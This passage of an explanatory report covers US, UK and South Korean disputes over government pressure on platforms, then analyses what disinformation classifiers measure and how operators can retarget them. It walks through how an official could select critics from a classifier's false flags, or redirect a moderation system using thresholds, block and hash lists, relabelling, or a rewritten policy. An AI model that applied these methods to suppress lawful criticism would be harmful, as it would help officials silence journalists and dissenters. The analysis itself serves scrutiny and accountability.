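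The majority also said that some of Doughty's findings appeared clearly wrong. For instance, he had described a Twitter portal as a channel for the White House's censorship requests, but the record showed that Twitter had mentioned the portal after an official asked it to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two others, thought at least one plaintiff had standing. Jill Hines, a health activist in Louisiana, had lost reach on Facebook while the White House was demanding stricter rules, and Alito considered the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional". The Louisiana Attorney General quotes the dissenters as saying the case involved "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", but in the dissent Alito attributes those words to Doughty.

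Both sides therefore overstate the ruling. The majority never reached the question of coercion, so it did not clear the officials. But the ruling does undercut the claim that the record proved a government campaign behind each removal. The standard is also very hard for any user to meet, because the platform and the government hold the evidence of why a post was removed.

### The settlements of 2026

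On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed an order that accused the previous administration of censoring Americans through the platforms and told agencies to stop. The government was still the defendant in the case, again called *Missouri v. Biden*, but it now agreed with the plaintiffs.

In March 2026 the two sides settled through a consent decree, which a court can enforce. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* describes it as a permanent ban on coercion by the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and CISA. But Particle News reports that it lasts ten years and protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the two states' official accounts, on five named platforms. Agencies may still tell a platform that a post is false, as long as they don't threaten the platform.

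In *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (Office of Eric Schmitt, 2026), US Senator Eric Schmitt, who brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. But the government admitted no wrongdoing, as Particle News notes, and no court made such a finding. In May the Justice Department (2026) also settled with Berenson. Its announcement condemned both "unlawful government coercion" and censorship that officials had "encouraged", though the law treats coercion and encouragement differently.

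The decree does not bind other agencies, including the Justice Department. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said the department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, and that Apple had done so. The demand was at least as direct as most of the messages in *Murthy*, though it did not concern disinformation.

### What Britain's monitoring units flagged

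Britain set up a Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019 and renamed it the National Security Online Information Team in 2023. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, used freedom-of-information and personal-data requests to find out what this and other government units had collected during the pandemic. Its 2023 report, *Ministry of Truth*, showed that officials and contractors had recorded criticism of government policy by the Conservative MP David Davis, the journalist Peter Hitchens and the Oxford professor Carl Heneghan. Ministers replied that the unit studied narratives and trends rather than individuals. But a file on a narrative inevitably names the people who put it forward, and these three were taking part in ordinary political debate.

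Those records mostly document monitoring. Evidence of requests comes from emails that British officials sent TikTok during the riots of August 2024. The US House Judiciary Committee published them a year later. The officials drew TikTok's attention to anti-immigrant posts and to claims of "two-tier" policing, the view that police treat some groups more harshly than others. Some posts during the riots called for attacks on a hostel for asylum seekers, which is a crime, but a complaint about two-tier policing is an opinion about the state, however inflammatory it may be during a riot.

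The government said that platforms decide for themselves what to remove. The published emails contain no explicit threat, but they came from the department responsible for the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Most of the Act's duties were not yet in force, and an independent regulator, not the department, imposes the fines. TikTok had some reason to keep the department happy, but that does not prove it acted out of fear.

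The department also paid the London company Faculty more than £2 million to build the Counter-Disinformation Data Platform, an AI tool that searches social media for narratives of concern. According to documents released to Big Brother Watch in 2025, the tool had a national security focus but could be "pivoted to focus on any priority area". The department thus presented the ease of repurposing it as an advantage. No public document lists the posts the tool selected, so it isn't known whether they included lawful political speech.

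### South Korea's law on false and manipulated information

In South Korea, the dispute is about an amendment to the country's network law. Newsday reported that the National Assembly passed it in December 2025 by 170 votes to 3, after a 24-hour filibuster and with much of the conservative opposition boycotting the vote. The amendment took effect on 7 July 2026.

The law covers content that is wholly or partly untrue, or altered so that people take it for fact. If a news organisation or large online channel spreads such content unlawfully and on purpose, to cause harm or make money, a court can award up to five times the proven loss. A publisher that caused 20 million won of damage (about $13,000) could owe up to 100 million won. According to the media regulator's answers in Jung (2026), in *[Q&A] Korea's 'fake news' law is in force*, a YouTube channel counts as large if it earns money, has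 posted at least three videos in three months, and has 100,000 subscribers or average views.

Platforms with more than a million daily users must accept complaints about false content and decide what to do about them, and they can consult outside fact-checkers. If they remove something, they must explain why to both sides, who then have six months to object. The regulator can order a platform to delete hate speech, with criminal penalties for refusing, but the platform decides what to do about content that is merely false. A government representative quoted in *It's Not Online Pre-Censorship* (Lee, 2026) stressed this and added that platforms are exempt from the enhanced damages.

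President Lee Jae Myung's Democratic Party argues that false information is a growing threat to democracy. A recent example is Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, who imposed martial law in December 2024 and justified sending troops to the election commission by citing suspicions of election fraud that had long been popular on conservative YouTube channels. As safeguards, the law exempts public-interest reporting that the publisher had good grounds to believe and lets defendants ask the court for an early ruling that the claim against them is meant to obstruct legitimate criticism, according to the law firm BKL.

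These safeguards would help the reporter who trusted a nurse's misreading of a delivery sheet, but only after someone had sued, which is the press groups' main objection. The Journalists Association of Korea said that the prospect of repeated claims and legal disputes would have an "unavoidable chilling effect" (Kim, 2026, *South Korean law targeting 'fake news' takes effect*, Associated Press). Before the vote, the Assembly's own expert had warned that banning information only for being false, when it infringes nobody's rights, could restrict expression too much. The Asia Business Daily reported the warning after the law took effect, in *Amended ICT Network Act Infringes on Freedom of Expression*. The office of Irene Khan, the UN rapporteur, told The Korea Times (2026) that she was following the law "very closely".

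The US House Judiciary Committee (2026) raised less careful objections in an August letter to the regulator. It wrote that the law does not define false information, would let the regulator fine users for what it "deems" false, and is aimed at American companies. The law does define false information, though extremely broadly. The fines, of up to 1 billion won (about $656,000), apply to publishers who keep spreading information after courts have ruled against it. Park (2026) reported in *Google, Meta, TikTok named under 'fake news' law* that the regulator's list of platforms includes Korean companies such as Naver and Kakao alongside Google, Meta, X and TikTok. The committee's more general worry, that companies will remove lawful posts to avoid trouble, is reasonable for any law of this type, including the EU's Digital Services Act, which Korea's Democratic Party took as a model.

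### The first decisions in South Korea

On the law's first day, a former television reporter, Lee Dong-jae, filed a complaint about a video on Kim Ou-joon's YouTube channel. The video alleged that Lee had threatened a businessman, and a court had already found a related post false, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘가짜뉴스법’ 시행 첫날 김어준 유튜브 채널 신고 당했다* (2026). Kim is one of the country's best-known supporters of the ruling Democratic Party, so the new law exposed the party's supporters as well as its critics.

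Korean platforms can refer difficult complaints to the Korea Internet Self-Regulatory Organization (KISO), an industry body. By early September, KISO had received 27 posts and ruled on 23, finding none to be false or manipulated information. Some were plainly untrue, such as a guesthouse listing that showed the lobby of a luxury hotel abroad. But KISO also requires that the publisher knew the content was false and intended harm or unfair gain, and that the post infringed someone's rights or the public interest. Lee (2026) reported in *Two Months Since the False and Manipulated Information Act Took Effect* that about 70% of the posts were reviews, promotions and consumer information. The other four posts were deleted or restricted under defamation rules before KISO ruled on them.

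On 22 September KISO ruled against three of 11 further posts and asked its members to remove them. One advertised clay beds by claiming that concrete floor heating had made South Korea first in the world for tuberculosis, and another passed off a rival's building work as the advertiser's own. The third used an AI-generated newspaper page to distort the history of the 1980 Gwangju uprising, according to 변 (2026), in *KISO 허위조작정보 조치 사례 나왔다…입법조사처는 “규제 재정비 필요”*. Only the third was political, and a 2021 law had already made it a crime to spread falsehoods about Gwangju.

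So far this looks nothing like the mass deletions that opponents feared. 김 (2026), in *[7·7법 점검] ② 최대 5배 가중 손해배상…로펌은 대비, 언론사 자문은 '잠잠'* reported that after 100 days, law firms had prepared for damages cases but news organisations were asking for little advice. But damages suits take longer than 100 days, and there is no record of the stories reporters drop. KISO's figures also exclude YouTube, where much of South Korea's political argument takes place. When the government asked platforms how they had handled false information, five Korean platforms answered and four overseas ones did not, according to Edaily's *구글·유튜브·인스타, 허위정보 얼마나 지웠나…정부도 모른다* (2026). The public record therefore shows a legal duty and a few decisions by Korean platforms, but almost nothing about the companies with the most political content.

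### The charge that critics of censorship are suppressing research

Researchers who study false information say the word "censorship" is now itself used to silence people. After the House committee began its investigation, Stanford's researchers faced subpoenas and lawsuits, and the university spent millions of dollars on legal costs. In 2024 it let the contracts of several staff at its Internet Observatory lapse, and the group stopped its work on elections. In April 2025 NSF cancelled grants for research on misinformation, saying it would not fund work that could be used to restrict protected speech. That standard could exclude even a study that never recommends removing anything.

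No researcher has a right to a federal grant, and Congress is entitled to ask how agencies spend money. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Representative Harriet Hageman, who sat on the subcommittee behind the NSF report, presents its findings as a reason for new legislation, the Preventing AI Censorship Act. Oversight of that kind is ordinary politics, but punishing people for their advocacy is much closer to coercion. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including the heads of two organisations that track online hate and disinformation, for pressing American platforms to suppress speech. Four of the five held no public office, so they could ask a platform to act but could not punish it for refusing.

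Fact-checkers have lost work too. In January 2025 Meta ended its partnership with independent fact-checkers in the United States, and Zuckerberg said they had been too politically biased. Trump, who had threatened to imprison Zuckerberg, was asked that day whether Meta was responding to those threats, and answered, "Probably." As with Facebook's ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made, the company made the decision, and outsiders can't tell how much fear of the government influenced it.

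## What does a disinformation classifier measure, if it cannot observe truth?

A disinformation classifier's score estimates how likely the people who labelled its training examples would have been to call a post false. If a post claims that a hospital has run out of oxygen, a fact-checker can phone the hospital, but the classifier has only the post and whatever else its designers give it, such as the account's history or a set of documents.

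### Where the label "false" comes from

The most careful labels are the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. LIAR, a widely used collection of short political statements, takes its labels from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation that grades claims on six levels. Building a yes-or-no classifier from these labels means splitting the scale in two. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, counted "barely true" as fake and "half true" as real, and called that boundary debatable. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check, so the training data omits the rest.

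Labelling by publisher takes less work than labelling each article, because one decision about an outlet covers thousands of articles. In the ISOT corpus, which Verma audited, 21,417 articles from Reuters are labelled real, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged are labelled fake. A true story from a flagged outlet is therefore labelled fake, and whoever keeps the list of outlets controls the label. The Russian regulator's topic list treats some publishers in much the same way.

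Researchers can also ask annotators, who read each post and give their opinion. This hands much of the control to whoever writes the instructions.

A government could instead label posts false when officials deny them. The oxygen post would then be labelled false as soon as the health ministry denied it. Russian courts already apply this rule to reports about the war. An agency that labelled its training posts this way would get a classifier that detects disagreement with a ministry. The classifier could still score very well when tested against more labels of the same kind.

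### The COVID-19 tweet labels

What a disinformation classifier measures depends on the questions that annotators answer, as a dataset of tweets about COVID-19 shows. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (Shaar, Alam et al., 2021) describes a competition in which teams trained models to answer seven yes-or-no questions about tweets in Arabic, Bulgarian and English. The questions were whether the tweet contains a verifiable claim; appears to contain false information; is of interest to the public; is harmful to a person, company, product or society; should be verified by a professional fact-checker; is harmful to society in particular; and should get the attention of a government entity.

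Annotators used a tweet's style, its metadata and the credibility of its sources to judge, "without fact-checking it", how likely it was to be false. *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2020) gives the full instructions and notes that a link to a reputable source could make an annotator more inclined to believe a claim. A provincial reporter who was first with the oxygen story would have no earlier report to link to.

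In a pilot, annotators judged whether 305 English tweets contained false information. They thought 37 probably or definitely did, 223 did not, and 45 were unclear. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a tweet made a factual claim, with a kappa above 0.9 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On most of the subjective questions, kappa was only 0.4 to 0.5.

The question about government attention had ten possible answers in the pilot. Besides "not interesting" and "not sure", annotators could say that a tweet deserved attention because it:

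- did one of the kinds of harm listed in the previous question, such as spreading panic or a bad cure
- blamed the authorities
- contained advice
- called for action
- discussed action already taken
- discussed a cure
- asked a question
- had some other relevance

The most common reason annotators chose for why a government should see a tweet was that it blamed the authorities. They chose this reason for 81 of the 504 English tweets (16%), nearly half of those they thought a government should see.

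This question has a harmless purpose. A health ministry ought to know when people blame it for a hospital without oxygen, and according to the annotators' instructions, such information might help a government plan or respond. But the same label can help an official find critics. The competition kept only the yes-or-no version, so a model trained on it would put a tweet blaming a minister in the same class as one asking when the virus will disappear. Anyone with the detailed labels could train a model to find blame directly, without labelling any new tweets. Such a model might not have worked well at first, since the best pilot model scored 58.7 out of 100 at choosing among the ten English answers, compared with 49.1 for always choosing the most common one.

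Teams in the competition also did better on government attention than on falsehood, relative to a simple baseline that gave every tweet the most common answer. The organisers scored teams by weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for the "yes" and "no" answers and weights each answer by how common it is. In English, the baseline scored 0.927 on falsehood, and no team beat it. On government attention, the baseline scored 0.821 and the winning team scored 0.889. In Arabic and Bulgarian, one team beat the baseline on falsehood, by 0.035 and 0.004. The English dataset had only 1,338 tweets, so teams might have done better with a larger one.

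The researchers later released 16,000 labelled tweets in four languages, described in Alam, Shaar and colleagues (2021), *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic*. Shaar and colleagues acknowledged that malicious actors could misuse systems built for the competition, but judged that the need for open, repeatable research outweighed that risk. There is no public evidence that a government has used the labels to look for critics.

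In a second competition at the same event, teams had to predict which of 1,890 posts the Chinese platform Weibo had removed, a label that had nothing to do with truth. An earlier model that used features of the language, such as how negative or idiomatic a post was, got 80% right on a task where guessing gets half. The organisers wanted to study censorship, but predicting a censor's decisions uses the same method as predicting a fact-checker's.

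### Models that read only the text

The simplest detectors look for patterns in the words. Verma trained several on the ISOT corpus, and one that only counts words and two-word phrases reached an F1 of 0.99. But a model given only the "subject" field scored 1.00, because the real and fake articles had no subject labels in common.

Removing that field, the name "Reuters" and thousands of duplicate articles lowered a similar model's F1 score only to 0.98. Also deleting the 1,000 most predictive words lowered it only to 0.93. The words that predicted real news included "said" and the days of the week, which are typical of news agency writing, while those that predicted fake news included "video" and "featured image", which are typical of websites. The model had learned to recognise publishers by their style, so it could mistake a true report on a small local site for a fake one.

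### Models that look at who shares a post

Network-based models classify a story by which accounts post and share it, how those accounts are linked and how fast the story spreads. This is reasonable, because research that Verma cites found that false news travels faster and further than true news. These models can also work across languages, and people can't evade them by rewording a post.

The weakness of network models is guilt by association. If opposition supporters have often shared posts labelled false, a model can give their next post a high score even if it is true. If the model also uses speed of spread, it could flag a true report that a hospital has no oxygen, because alarming news spreads quickly. An official who wanted to target a movement would hardly need to change such a model, because it already sorts people by their associations.

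### Matching posts to checked claims

Claim matching compares a new post with a database of claims people have already checked. It is the easiest design to audit, because each match leads back to an article that explains the verdict. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) searched about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles and found the right one among the top three results for 96% of claims.

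That figure applies only to claims that were already in the database. When the oxygen story first appears, the database contains nothing similar, or only a debunked rumour about another hospital. A loose match to that rumour could suppress a true report. Whoever can add entries controls what gets flagged, so a ministry with that power could have every copy of the oxygen post flagged by adding one entry.

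### Language models that retrieve evidence

Newer systems come closest to checking a fact. They search for documents about a claim, give the most relevant ones to a large language model and ask it for a verdict. DeVerna and colleagues tested how often 15 models agreed with PolitiFact's verdicts on about 6,000 claims. Without search or documents, standard models had an F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's F1 by 0.50, and when the researchers supplied PolitiFact summaries instead, it reached about 0.90. Across all the models, the summaries raised F1 by 233% on average.

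Each summary, however, ended with PolitiFact's verdict. A model could score well by finding the right summary and copying its last line, so the experiment barely tests whether models can weigh evidence. It is much better evidence that they follow the source they are given. If the collection held only ministry statements and state news agency reports, the same system would probably label the oxygen post false and cite those documents.

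Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, altered the evidence given to fact-checking models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got 80% of English claims right with intact articles, but only 17% after Shah changed details in 70% of the most relevant sentences. Nearly all the claims were false, so the drop mostly reflects how often the model stopped calling them false. Someone who can edit the documents can evidently change the verdict without changing the model.

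A fact-checking model's verdicts depend less on how its search is slanted than on the collection it searches. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, had a model write passages supporting, refuting and neutrally discussing each of 500 claims, then used each passage to search for evidence. About half the documents retrieved for each slant were unique to it, but the final verdicts barely changed. All three searches used the same collection, so they probably shared enough evidence to support the same verdict. Without the collection, the model labelled 133 claims false instead of 334, and labelled nearly half of the 500 as lacking enough evidence.

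Models also sometimes give a verdict without relevant evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model received only documents about other claims and should have given no verdict, but it gave one on 43 of 300 claims. A larger model did so on 21. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that models underuse the answers "not enough information" and "conflicting", which are often the only justified ones for breaking news. Good evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system that retrieved all the evidence and still gave a wrong final answer. Its first verdict was "supported", but a validation step found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

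Some developers avoid the problem by not offering such verdicts at all, as with CoPE, a policy-conditioned classifier whose intended uses exclude judging truthfulness.

### How well detectors handle new topics, languages and events

A detector that has learned to recognise falsehood should keep working when the subject changes. Verma tested this by training models on some topics and evaluating them on others, and then on the LIAR dataset. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025) added unfamiliar topics to a test of health and science texts, but took them from familiar sources. *MANTIS* (2026) trained a detector on English celebrity news and applied it to Chinese social media posts. The table also includes Shah's results for different languages with the evidence left intact.

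| What changed | Model | Result on familiar data | Result after the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later articles, same publishers | Word counts | F1 0.99 | F1 0.98 | Verma |
| New topics | Word counts | F1 0.99 | F1 0.81 | Verma |
| New topics | DistilBERT, a small language model | F1 above 0.99 | F1 0.26 | Verma |
| New topics, familiar sources | BioBERT, trained on medical text | F1 0.89 | F1 0.83 | *Four Shades of Life Sciences* |
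| English to Chinese | MANTIS | – | 61% accuracy | *MANTIS* |
| English to Romanian | Llama 3.1 8B | 80% accuracy | 18% accuracy | Shah |

Models performed well on new events and even new topics when the publishers stayed the same, which suggests that they were relying on the source. On the LIAR dataset, Verma's models ranked a random false claim above a random true one only 54% to 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%. LIAR's one-sentence claims are much shorter than news articles, so the change of format may explain part of the low scores.

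DistilBERT's failure on new topics is the most worrying result, because its score on familiar topics did not predict it. The model scored above 0.99 on held-out articles from its training topics, but it labelled almost everything fake on new ones. Its score fell partly because only 12% of articles in the new-topic test were fake, compared with 46% in the standard test. With the mix of real and fake articles held constant, DistilBERT's F1 was 0.69 and the word-count model's was 0.94.

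Accuracy in a given language depends heavily on the model. Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, got 34% of the Romanian claims right, while Llama got 18%. Translating the claims into English raised Llama's score to 51%. Larger and newer models should do better, but *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were still less accurate on COVID-19 and public health than on technology. GPT-5.1 was also comparatively weak on local news, and the oxygen post is about both public health and local news.

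Detectors are hard to test on genuinely new events. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined a benchmark of fact-checks published after the models' training data ended, and found that some concerned old facts, such as a 1986 US law. A model can answer those from memory, so a good score on the benchmark may be weak evidence of how it would perform in the first hours of a crisis.

### Why most flags can be wrong

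Even a fairly good detector makes many mistakes when false posts are rare. In this invented example, a platform scans 1,000,000 posts, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are false. The classifier flags 90% of the false posts (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the others (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Other posts | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
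| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 24,400 flagged posts, 4,500 are false, so precision is about 18%, even though the classifier labels about 98% of all posts correctly. In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are false, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then precision is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.45%.

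A higher threshold would improve precision, but the classifier would miss more false posts. Nobody knows what share of posts on a platform are false, and that share depends on who defines "false".

### Choosing critics from the flags

Suppose that 5% of the posts in the invented example criticise the government, and that the classifier treats them like the rest. It flags 1,220 of them, of which 225 are false and 995 are not. An official with the staff to pursue 500 cases could pick them at random from all 24,400 flags, in which case about 25 would concern critics, or could pick all 500 from the flagged posts that criticise the government.

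In either case the official can truthfully say that a neutral classifier flagged every post. An audit would find no political bias, because the classifier flags critics at the same rate as everyone else. The bias enters only afterwards, when the official pursues 41% of the flagged critics and nobody else. If the official chooses which flagged critics to pursue without checking their posts, about 92 of the 500 cases will involve false statements, and the official can publicize those.

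The same method works against a chosen person. If errors were independent, a reporter who published 100 accurate posts would have an 87% chance of having at least one wrongly flagged. Real errors cluster around particular subjects and styles, so some reporters would get many flags and others none. But an official targeting several critics could still expect to find wrongly flagged posts by most of them.

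There is no publicly documented case of an official choosing critics from a classifier's flags in this way. The calculation shows only that doing so would be easy, and hard to detect from the classifier's accuracy figures.

### Does low accuracy protect critics?

A classifier this unreliable is still useful to an official who already knows whom to punish, because that official can ignore the other flags. A defence lawyer could tell the court that four out of five flags are wrong, but this argument works only if the operator discloses the error rate and the judge cares about it. The errors do hinder an agency that wants to find unknown critics, since its staff would have to read thousands of harmless posts. They also hinder one that wants to remove posts automatically without angering ordinary users. The weak results for extremist groups in the Russian regulator's leaked tests would have caused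 the regulator this kind of trouble.

A classifier's errors can give officials a pretext for censorship. One that never flagged a true statement would give an official no excuse to pursue a truthful reporter, whereas one with a 2% false-positive rate would provide 19,900 excuses in the invented example. That is a good reason to demand high precision before anyone attaches penalties to a flag. But better accuracy wouldn't protect critics who make honest mistakes, like the Turkish editor Mehmet Yetim, if officials overlooked the same mistakes by their supporters. And if the label "false" records what a ministry denies, a more accurate classifier would be better at finding statements the ministry would deny, which would make it more useful for censorship.

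The classifier's accuracy therefore matters less to a targeted critic than who defined the label and how officials choose which flagged posts to pursue. The reporter with the oxygen story could ask how many posts scored above 0.83 without anyone pursuing their authors, though only the operator has that list. If there were thousands, a high score doesn't explain why the police pursued this reporter.

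## What has to change for a classifier to be given a new target?

An operator can make a classifier target critics by changing its threshold, a list of accounts or files, its training labels or its written policy. In a traditional classifier, changing the threshold takes seconds, while changing the definition of a violation can take many people weeks. Policy-conditioned classifiers read the policy each time they label a post, so changing the definition takes almost as little time and labor as changing the threshold.

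### The threshold

The threshold is usually one number in a settings file, and any engineer with permission to edit the file can change it. Lowering it flags more posts that resemble violations, including jokes and home remedies as well as the post about the hospital's oxygen, so it is a clumsy way to target critics. An operator could target them more precisely with two thresholds, such as 0.95 for most posts and 0.80 for posts that name the health ministry. The system would then remove the oxygen post, which scored 0.83, but leave up a post about a private clinic with the same score.

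Outsiders would see only that the platform removed more posts, which also happens when users break the rules more often. They could test whether posts that name the ministry face a different threshold by publishing many pairs of posts that differ only in whether they name it, and comparing how many of each kind stay up. But a spam filter might remove the test posts first.

### Lists of accounts and files

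Moderation systems often also use lists of accounts, websites or phrases to block or allow. Adding an entry requires no machine-learning skill. During the fighting of May 2021, a contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to Instagram's block list without retraining a model.

An exemption list can help a censor as much as a block list. If a rule on false health claims exempts officials and state media, a ministry's false denial stays up while a reporter's true post can still be removed. Meta's "cross-check" programme gave politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra protection from mistaken removals, and covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The public learned its scale from internal documents that a former employee gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. Exempt users have no reason to complain, and blocked users can't tell whether a list or a high classifier score caused the block.

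A hash list does the same for files. If someone adds the fingerprint of the reporter's photo of empty oxygen cylinders, the system can remove every copy, whatever the caption. An auditor who reads the list sees only strings of characters and needs the original photo to identify an entry. Some companies share hash lists, such as the one the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs for its members, so one wrong entry can affect several platforms. An outsider with the photo can upload it to see whether it is removed, but won't learn who listed it. Hash matching can't find a photo that nobody has listed, so it can suppress known stories but not discover new critics.

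### Labels and retraining

A traditional classifier is trained on labelled posts, not on the text of the policy it enforces. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that it infers the policy from what the posts labelled as violations have in common and how they differ from the others. Giving it a new target requires policy staff to write new instructions, labellers to apply them to thousands of posts, and engineers to retrain and test the model. At Meta, the artificial intelligence teams build general models, and separate "integrity" teams build on them to enforce the company's policies.

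Anyone involved in retraining a classifier for a new target could refuse or tell a journalist, which gives some protection against a secret change. From outside, though, the change looks like any other model update.

Retraining is also getting easier. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a system in which one model summarizes a post in writing and a second model judges the summary. When the policy changes, only the second model needs retraining. When it was trained on no real examples of violations, its F1 score came within 0.2% of that of a version trained on the full data. An agency that wanted to catch a new kind of criticism might therefore not need to collect real examples of it first.

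A government may not need new labels, because its past takedown orders already show which posts it wanted removed. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on such records to predict the countries in which Twitter had withheld a tweet. They used English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020, including some withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia.

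| Country | Withheld tweets in the data | Best trained model (weighted F1) | GPT-4o without training (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 39,447 | 95 | 41 |
| France | 36,197 | 96 | 36 |
| Turkey | 37,243 | 92 | 80 |
| India | 5,028 | 87 | 66 |
| Russia | 4,669 | 86 | 44 |

Across all five countries, the two best models reached a weighted F1 of about 93 out of 100, although each had only about a billion parameters. GPT-4o, which had to rely on general knowledge, was right about 53% of the time. These scores come from different measures and samples, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two models learned something specific from the records. The withheld tweets included hate speech and gambling advertisements, but in India and Turkey political posts were the largest group.

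These scores probably overstate how well a model would predict a government's next orders. The tweets repeat many of the same words and names, so a model can do well by recognising old controversies. English-language tweets are also a poor sample of what people write in Turkey or Russia. Yadav and colleagues built the models to study censorship and warned against using them for surveillance. But a government has a fuller record of its own orders than any researcher can get from Twitter. The Turkish authorities, for instance, could train a model on all the posts from the thousands of X accounts named in Turkish orders in autumn 2026, though there is no public evidence that they have.

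### Editing past decisions

Some newer systems keep the labels outside the model, so an operator can change them without retraining it. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that researchers at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, helped develop. The system holds a library of posts that moderators have labelled. It summarises a new post and finds the 16 most similar cases in the library. Each case counts as a vote for its own label if it is similar enough to meet that case's own threshold. If none is, the system sends the post to a person.

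To change the policy, the operator edits the labels or thresholds of individual cases. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about "male-female opposition", a category in which harm often appears as sarcasm or "value-laden narratives" rather than open abuse. A category that broad could include ordinary arguments about women's rights. When a policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 posts, the system's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while that of a conventionally trained model fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. The comparison is less impressive if only the system's case library, and not the conventional model, received the new labels. Someone also had to decide which labels to change.

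The library stores a reason for each label, so a company's auditors could trace a removal to the cases that caused it, but users see only the result.

### Classifiers that take the policy as an input

A policy-conditioned classifier needs neither new labels nor a library of cases, only a new written policy. A set-up guide, ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE*, tells operators that this classifier has no predefined categories and that they should describe in their own words what they want to find. (ROOST is an organisation that promotes open-source online safety tools.)

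Models trained on fixed categories often can't apply a new policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard, a safety classifier with a built-in list of harms, on posts from the social network Bluesky. It scored an F1 of 0.14, while the general-purpose model it is based on scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full Bluesky policy did not close the gap. This is a defect for a platform with unusual rules, but it would also hinder an official who wanted to use the model against critics.

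### How Zentropi trained CoPE

CoPE, short for Content Policy Evaluator, is a small language model from the San Francisco company Zentropi. A model trained on ordinary examples of hate speech can score well without using the written policy, because most policies classify the obvious cases the same way. To prevent this, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained their model on the same posts many times, with different policies and different correct answers. They call this method contradictory example training.

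Suppose a post says that everyone from a certain town is a thief. A strict hate speech policy might forbid any insult to a group, so the correct answer would be 1, for a violation. A permissive policy might forbid only threats of violence, so the correct answer would be 0. A model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would give the same answer under both policies, and one of those answers would be wrong.

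The team worked on seven harm areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity, which it defined as incivility towards other people in a conversation. For each area it wrote a moderate "seed" policy and four variants, ranging from highly permissive to extremely stringent. In some areas it then made three to five versions of each policy with smaller changes, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. This produced roughly 15 to 25 policies from a single seed, each with its own labels for the same posts.

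The method works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To find unclear wording, the team used a process they call binocular labeling. They had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, paraphrase a policy, and a GPT-4-based moderation tool then labelled the same posts under both versions. People reviewed only the posts that received different labels, revised the policy, and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

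Chakrabarti and colleagues write that the training data for their classifier, CoPE, "deliberately precludes the internalization of any coherent set of values". The policies used in training had to be clear, but they didn't have to be wise. This lets a strict children's forum and a permissive political forum use the same model. It also means that nothing in the training would lead CoPE to treat a policy against criticism of a minister differently from one against drug sales.

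The team did not test CoPE on a policy against political criticism, and its results on seven familiar kinds of harm don't establish how well it would find such criticism. The team also left out policies that require judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended.

### CoPE's results and its successor

The team tested CoPE on posts and policies that it had kept out of the training data. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

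| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Zentropi's own test | 91 | 87 |
| Hate speech, public Ethos test | 84 | 84 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 |

CoPE has 9 billion parameters, which its developers estimate is about 1% of the size of the largest models, and runs on a single consumer-grade graphics processor. An organisation can therefore use it without sending posts to an outside company. The developers tested it only in US English. Five of the six tests in the table probably favoured CoPE, because they used Zentropi's own data, labelled in much the same way as the training data. On the public Ethos test, CoPE only tied with GPT-4o.

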